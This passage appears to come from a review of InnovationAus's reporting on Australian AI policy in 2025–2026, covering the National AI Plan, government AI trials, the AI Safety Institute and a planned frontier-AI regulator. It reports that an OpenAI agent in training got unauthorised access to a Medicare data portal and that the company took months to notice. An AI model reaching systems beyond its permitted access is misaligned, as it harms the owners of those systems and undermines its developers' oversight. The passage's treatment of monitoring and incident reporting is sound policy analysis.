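Other critics wanted funding more than regulation. Sue Keay, who directs the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, complained that the government was only beginning to assess the country's computing power when other countries had been building theirs since at least 2018. The Australian Academy of Science said the plan had concrete actions only on data centres. These complaints are much closer to InnovationAus's interest in local industry than the argument over liability is.

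In the notes for InnovationAus' *NewsWrap Friday 5 December 2025* (2025), Hendry and Riley promised "a deep dive into industry reaction" to the plan. They mentioned no other reaction there, such as from the academics or consumer groups, though the conversation may have covered more. Industry was a reasonable place for this outlet to start, but companies had got most of what they wanted, and the strongest objections came from outside industry.

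### The abandoned advisory body

InnovationAus was tougher on the plan's omissions. The government had promised a permanent group of outside experts to follow Husic's temporary one, but the plan didn't mention it. In written answers to questions from Liberal senator Jane Hume, the department said appointments to the body "will not proceed". InnovationAus reported the answer, and SmartCompany and Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) followed up the story. The notes for InnovationAus' *NewsWrap Friday 12 December 2025* (2025) list the story among the week's main subjects.

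A spokesperson for Ayres told InnovationAus that "a more dynamic and responsible approach" had superseded the proposal. The department would rely on the institute, existing mechanisms and "targeted consultations". But SmartCompany noted that the institute would have no standing group of outside experts, whereas the advisory body would have included people from universities, industry and civil society. The government could now choose whom to consult each time, and on which questions.

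The 2024 budget set aside $21.6 million for both the National AI Centre and the advisory body, so the saving was less than the full amount.

People with opposing views on AI policy criticised the decision. In *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI* (2025), Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, complained that businesses had lost their voice on AI policy. Pocock thought business already had too much say. SmartCompany quoted him accusing the government of "basically giving us industry lines" and urging ministers to listen to independent researchers. An advisory body with members from all these groups would at least have let them discuss their disagreements directly.

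In February 2026, Information Age reported on documents released under a Senate order. They showed that the department had spent 15 months and nearly $200,000 reducing almost 300 applicants to a shortlist of 12. Officials were then told to blame the cancellation on the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI". InnovationAus had been the first to uncover the decision, and the documents made the official explanation look much weaker.

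### The government's own use of AI

While ministers argued about rules for companies, their departments were trying AI on their own staff. InnovationAus' *APS heavyweights sit out Microsoft Copilot trial* reported in early 2024 that more than 7,400 public servants were testing Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for its office software, in a six-month trial initially costed at $1.2 million. The agencies sitting it out were the Department of Defence and Services Australia, which runs welfare payments and Medicare. InnovationAus' *Services Aus finally enlists in APS Copilot trial* later reported that Services Australia had joined with only weeks to go.

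The participant figure was close to the number of licences but perhaps not to the number of users. iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial leader to direct DTA AI strategy* put the final totals at 7,769 licences and 5,765 users. It also dated the launch to March, but InnovationAus' January date better fits a six-month trial ending in June. InnovationAus seems to have made a larger mistake in writing that the two absent agencies employed more than 130,000 public servants. The whole federal public service had fewer than 200,000, so the figure may include military personnel.

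The results of the government's Copilot trial were encouraging, if not quite as good as the headline numbers suggest. The Digital Transformation Agency's official assessment, *Evaluation of the whole-of-government trial of Copilot for Microsoft 365* (2024), found that 86% of participants wanted to keep using Copilot, but only one in three used it daily. Training made a large difference, with 75% of those who had three or more forms of it feeling confident with the tool, 28 percentage points more than those who had one. The Treasury (2025), in its own evaluation, found that a quarter of its participants were using Copilot frequently by the end. It attributed some of the low use to a gap between expectations and reality.

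The government then built its own platform, GovAI. InnovationAus' *Finance leaves GovAI door ajar to sovereign models* reported that it had launched in late July 2025 to give officials a secure place to experiment. Gallagher (2025), in *GovAI launch marks major milestone for AI in APS*, confirms the date, announcing the launch on 31 July. The story's news was that Anthropic's Claude would be the next model on the platform and that Australian models might follow. Marcel Gabriel, the finance department official in charge, told the outlet he wanted to bring "as many as we can on board".

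This story suited InnovationAus because it connected government purchasing with sovereign AI, two of its main topics. But the opportunity for sovereign AI remained limited. The platform's models in 2026, listed in iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*, came from American companies and France's Mistral. The government hosted the chat service's models in Australia, which helps protect its data, but the models are still foreign.

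On 12 November 2025, the Australian Government (2025) announced a plan for the whole public service. It promised every federal public servant access to generative AI, training, and guidance on safe use, as well as an in-house assistant called GovAI Chat. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service* also included an AI review committee and clearer expectations of outside contractors. Riley and Brookes discussed the plan in InnovationAus' *NewsWrap Friday 14 November 2025* (2025).

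Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer in 2026. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* says these officers would "drive adoption". For *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* (2025), iTnews asked 30 departments and agencies about their plans and found that most of the jobs seemed likely to go to existing senior staff. Some of the officers might also be the official accountable for following the government's AI policy, which would make one person responsible both for getting colleagues to use AI and for making sure they used it properly.

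The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan*, a briefing printed at the end of June 2026, describes GovAI Chat as a secure service with auditable responses, and iTnews reported that staff were testing a beta version. But agencies already had an older and simpler duty to tell the public how they use AI, and *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting* (Johnson, 2026) described research showing that many were failing to report properly. The government was meanwhile asking companies to manage AI responsibly without new legal duties.

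## 2026: a parliamentary inquiry, the OpenAI breach and a planned regulator

In early 2026 InnovationAus's podcasts gave more attention to AI investment than to rules. In March McLeod interviewed Walsh, who had served on Husic's expert group. InnovationAus said they discussed what Australia would need, "including government investment in Australian capability", to benefit from AI and limit its risks. The same month, Riley and Hendry discussed federal money for an AI research centre that wouldn't arrive until 2028. They also covered the government's long-awaited principles for data centres, which by then had become "expectations".

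AI regulation was under discussion again by May. The notes for InnovationAus' *NewsWrap* (2026) of 8 May list "growing calls for stronger AI oversight" alongside changes to federal purchasing rules, but do not name anyone making those calls.

### The AI Safety Institute's first months

InnovationAus had reported that the institute would open early in 2026. In April the industry department was still holding information sessions about setting it up for unions, industry groups and community advocates. In May Australia signed agreements to share testing methods and expertise with Britain's AI Security Institute and its Canadian counterpart. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney in July, Charlton introduced Kate Conroy as the institute's leader. Her team included people who had worked at the British institute and Google DeepMind.

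Charlton said the institute had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. He did not name the models or give any results in the speech.

Charlton gave more detail about two research projects. One, with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, looked at what happens when many AI agents (systems that act with limited supervision) interact. He compared this to traffic, where a jam can form even when every driver obeys the rules. The other, led by the science agency CSIRO, examined how people can check that a capable AI system is doing what they intended. In a July statement, the Attorney-General's Department said the Gradient Institute project was already finished.

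Australia's AI Safety Institute has memorandums of understanding with frontier AI companies, according to its *About us* page. Australian researchers have contributed to international tests of AI agents for risks such as data leaks and cyber threats.

Charlton defended the National AI Plan's reliance on existing regulators, with stronger powers where necessary, saying it would mean "faster rules", not fewer. He also said that Australia doesn't let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification and shouldn't let unaligned AI into critical infrastructure. But an aviation authority can ground a plane that fails its checks, and the institute had no such power over a model, so the comparison was a better argument for a regulator than for the policy he was defending.

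### The Office of AI and the Australian Standards for AI

On 15 July Prime Minister Albanese gave his own department a leading role in AI policy. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, a new office within the department would design and legislate national AI standards and "unlock AI training in Australia", working with the industry department and its ministers.

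In July, Albanese's main concerns were data centres and copyright. Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, large data centres would be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. They would also have to cut consumption when the grid needed it and use water as efficiently as possible. On copyright, Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year* reported that Albanese considered anything less than artists' control over their work to be "theft".

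The standards would be mandatory, but Albanese said the government wouldn't "try and legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment. Sharma, from the opposition, had made much the same argument to InnovationAus a year earlier.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement "significant" and expected legislation in early 2027. Rita Matulionyte, an academic writing for ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, wrote that the government had chosen "softer standards" over hard regulation such as the mandatory guardrails, though she considered the standards and the new office a good starting point. Both readings are reasonable, because binding rules for data centres were new, but rules on matters such as water use don't require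 developers to test whether their models are safe.

InnovationAus' podcasts followed the data centre part closely. In late August, InnovationAus (2026) reported that Albanese had relaxed the energy rules to win over Queensland and the Northern Territory, and that a "federal-versus-state stoush" had started within days. In October, introducing Riley's guest Dennett, a data centre industry lobbyist, InnovationAus wrote that data centres had become a focus for public worries about the future and "the subject of massive government FOMO". The 7 November episode drew lessons for Australia from the role of data centres in the American midterm elections.

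### The Medicare portal breach

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public data portal connected to Australia's universal healthcare system. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reported that this happened during the company's internal training and evaluation. OpenAI discovered it in August and told the Australian authorities in September, through a general email address.

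*Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, described the breach as the first of its kind. The information the agent took has since become public. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response, and Albanese told its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long to inform the government.

OpenAI took about two months to notice what its agent had done, and then some weeks to tell the government. A duty to report incidents would help only with the second delay, since a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Reducing the first delay calls for better monitoring inside the company.

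The breach was also awkward for the government, which was relying on existing law. ABC News reported that it was unclear whether the incident had broken any Australian law. When Charlton argued in July that Australia should deal with AI misbehaviour while it was "still confined to the testing lab", an agent in training had already got into an Australian government system, though nobody in Canberra knew and OpenAI apparently didn't either.

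### The committee and sovereign AI

Parliament had set up the Joint Select Committee in August, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The inquiry therefore began before the government learned of the breach, which later became one of the committee's main subjects.

The committee sat for four consecutive days in the first full week of October. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the committee and apologised to its members. Kwon said that new monitoring allowed staff to stop training if a model used the internet in a way it wasn't supposed to, and that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents in Australia. Anthropic also appeared at the hearing.

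On 7 October Hendry reported that local technology companies and AI experts had appealed for sovereign AI to "a Senate committee". This was probably the Joint Select Committee, which includes senators and was holding hearings that week. The distinction matters for finding the transcript, and because a joint committee also includes members of the lower house, where governments are formed.

The witnesses were criticising a policy that the government had only just adopted. The government wanted American companies to train frontier models in Australia, while Albanese warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". Training a model in an Australian data centre brings construction, some skilled jobs and perhaps some bargaining power, but the model is sovereign only in a weak sense because the American company still owns it and decides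 who can use it and on what terms.

Building the capability in Australia would avoid that dependence, but King, the productivity commissioner whom InnovationAus interviewed in 2025, had opposed subsidies for Australian language models. Local firms would also have to offer tools good enough for government use, or officials would pay more for worse ones.

The witnesses' boldest proposal was to bypass free trade agreements. These agreements commonly require a government to let companies from partner countries compete for its contracts on equal terms, with exceptions for matters such as national security. Australia could try to stretch those exceptions, or break the rules and risk retaliation against its exporters. In Hendry's summary, the witnesses wanted the government to bypass the agreements "if that is what it takes" to buy from local companies in the national interest.

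InnovationAus had been exploring the same question in its own podcast series, *Resilience through Capability*, which began on 3 September. In the first episode, Hendry asked Marcel Zalloua of ResetData, an Australian AI computing company, whether the country would capture the value of AI or "simply provide the infrastructure that powers it". A week later, McLeod discussed digital sovereignty and government purchasing with the head of security at TechnologyOne, an Australian software company. Both guests' companies could gain if the government bought more Australian technology. InnovationAus's notes for the two episodes don't name a sponsor.

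### The letter with tracked changes

On the night of 12 October the committee wrote to Albanese with early recommendations, and some of them were tough. Xinhua reported that it wanted the government to:

- place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents
- give security agencies early access to new models, as a condition of training them in Australia
- immediately review the protections on its own data
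- review copyright settings, since AI companies overseas were training on Australian work without paying for it.

The committee also proposed a continuing parliamentary inquiry into AI that could carry out quick reviews of new regulation.

InnovationAus was more interested in how the letter had come about. In the notes for its 17 October podcast, it called this "an unusual letter", with tracked changes "indicating the depth of input from the PM's office". It thought this had been enough to put "a carefully constructed campaign to 'earn' social licence onto shaky ground". Social licence means public acceptance of an industry or technology, and Charlton had said in July that AI's social licence was precarious.

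The AAP report was a little more careful. Its headline in The Queenslander, *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026), presented the vetting as fact, but the summary said one senator was worried about interference, and the caption said only that the government "has been accused" of it.

If the prime minister's office did edit the letter, it was helping to write advice to the prime minister. Parliament sets up committees partly to scrutinise the government, so this would weaken the claim that the recommendations were independent, even if every member agreed with the final text. But tracked changes can range from correcting a job title to removing a recommendation, and the podcast notes include no example of an edit. The final recommendations would still put outside experts inside some of the world's most valuable companies, so any editing can't have removed everything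 the industry might dislike.

### Toby Walsh and the committee

Walsh had already criticised the inquiry for a different reason. In an opinion piece in *The Guardian* on 7 October, he wrote that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. He appeared before the committee two weeks later.

Brookes (2026) reported in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* that the hearing "turned awkward" when the deputy chair, Liberal senator Jonathon Duniam, "bickered" with Walsh. Duniam demanded to know why Walsh hadn't given the committee the tough questions he thought it should have asked.

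Duniam was partly right. Few MPs are AI specialists, and an academic who knows what to ask can help by telling them beforehand. But preparing for a witness like Kwon is the committee's job, and an outside expert is entitled to comment on how well its members did it. Brookes's wording and a headline about bruised egos make Duniam look thin-skinned. InnovationAus took a similarly playful tone on that week's podcast, promising to explain what Walsh had said "that got members cranky".

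Walsh wasn't alone in his doubts. *AI Select Committee*, an opinion piece published on 14 October on the Australia Institute think tank's site The Point, asked in its headline whether the inquiry was "an exercise in scrutiny, or a corporate sales pitch". The letter of 12 October is some evidence against a sales pitch, because a committee that had accepted one would hardly have asked for independent experts inside the companies. But if its questions are soft, the public still loses the chance to hear an executive explain, under pressure, why it took until September to tell the government about a breach in June.

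The dispute made a good story, but it was more about manners than policy. Brookes's summary doesn't include what Walsh told the committee about regulating AI.

### The planned regulator

On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would create an AI safety regulator. The same day the government released the 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September, after the breach came to light. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the government had accepted them all.

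At least some of the 18 recommendations were only to consider measures, so accepting them does not mean deciding to introduce those measures. These measures included mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions), and criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules.

The regulator would enforce legislated standards on every frontier AI company that operates in Australia. According to the reports by Xinhua and ABC News, these companies would have to:

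- allow independent evaluation of their models
- identify and manage serious risks
- maintain security controls throughout a model's development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents, including misaligned behaviour.

Companies that failed to comply would face financial penalties, but the government hadn't yet said how large. The size matters because a fine that would ruin an Australian start-up might be trivial for OpenAI.

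The duties fit the June breach fairly well. Security controls during development should make an agent in training less likely to get into someone else's system, and OpenAI would have had to report the incident quickly once it knew. But the standards would cover much less of the economy than the 2024 guardrails, which also applied to organisations that use high-risk AI. The standards alone wouldn't help a job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's software.

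It is also unclear which companies would be covered. According to ABC News, the government's documents define frontier AI only as whichever models are the most advanced at the time. Under that definition, a model could stop counting as frontier AI after a year or two because newer models had overtaken it, even though it was just as dangerous as before. A regulator will need a more exact definition, such as a list of capabilities or a threshold for computing power.

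Albanese called Australia "a first mover", although the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The planned regulator was a bigger change by Australian standards, because less than a year earlier the government had chosen to rely on existing laws, and in 2023 the Tech Council had argued against a single AI regulator.

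Some coverage overstated the plan's progress. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, counted six obligations under a headline announcing that Australia had legislated them, but the article itself expected legislation in early 2027. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* was more accurate, as iTnews had been about the guardrails in January 2024, and its summary linked the plan directly to the Medicare incident.

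InnovationAus's coverage of the announcement is harder to judge. Web searches found no article or signed column from the outlet on the breach, the regulator or the committee's final report, though this may be due more to the site's log-in than to a lack of interest. Its mid-November notes for a 21-minute podcast don't mention the regulator. They begin with Microsoft, which had spent a Friday "demonstrating to government why supplier concentration risk is a problem". But these few lines are a poor guide to a week's news coverage, and they don't show what Riley or Hendry thought of the regulator.

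### The committee's final report

The Joint Select Committee published its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee supported an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced, and a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor the technology.

On copyright, the committee wanted AI companies to pay Australian creators for training models on their work. It recommended a mechanism to make payment easier to enforce, with penalties for companies that don't comply. After the first week of hearings, InnovationAus had identified copyright as the hardest problem. Even with such a mechanism, someone still has to work out whose work a model was trained on and what that work was worth.

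The local technology firms got part of what they had asked for. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee wanted computing capacity reserved for domestic use, as well as conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. Reserved capacity would help Australian companies that lack the computing power to build their own models, but it wouldn't bring them customers, which was the purpose of the demand for government contracts.

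The committee also supported foreign companies training frontier models and the data centres this needs, subject to national standards for areas such as energy and water. It seems to have considered local and foreign AI compatible, but the firms Hendry reported on feared that foreign AI would crowd out local AI.

The committee also wanted employers to consult workers before introducing new AI tools. Witnesses had told it that staff often experience AI as something managers impose on them. Dynamic Business quoted research by ADP, a payroll company, in which 44% of Australian workers used AI several times a week but only 13% expected it to improve their job responsibilities over the next year. The committee asked for programs to help small and medium-sized businesses, which wanted to use AI more but lacked the money and staff.

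None of the committee's recommendations had become law by 24 November, and the government's own bill for the regulator wasn't due until early 2027. Mills noted that privacy rules from a 2024 act would take effect sooner, on 10 December 2026. They require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people.
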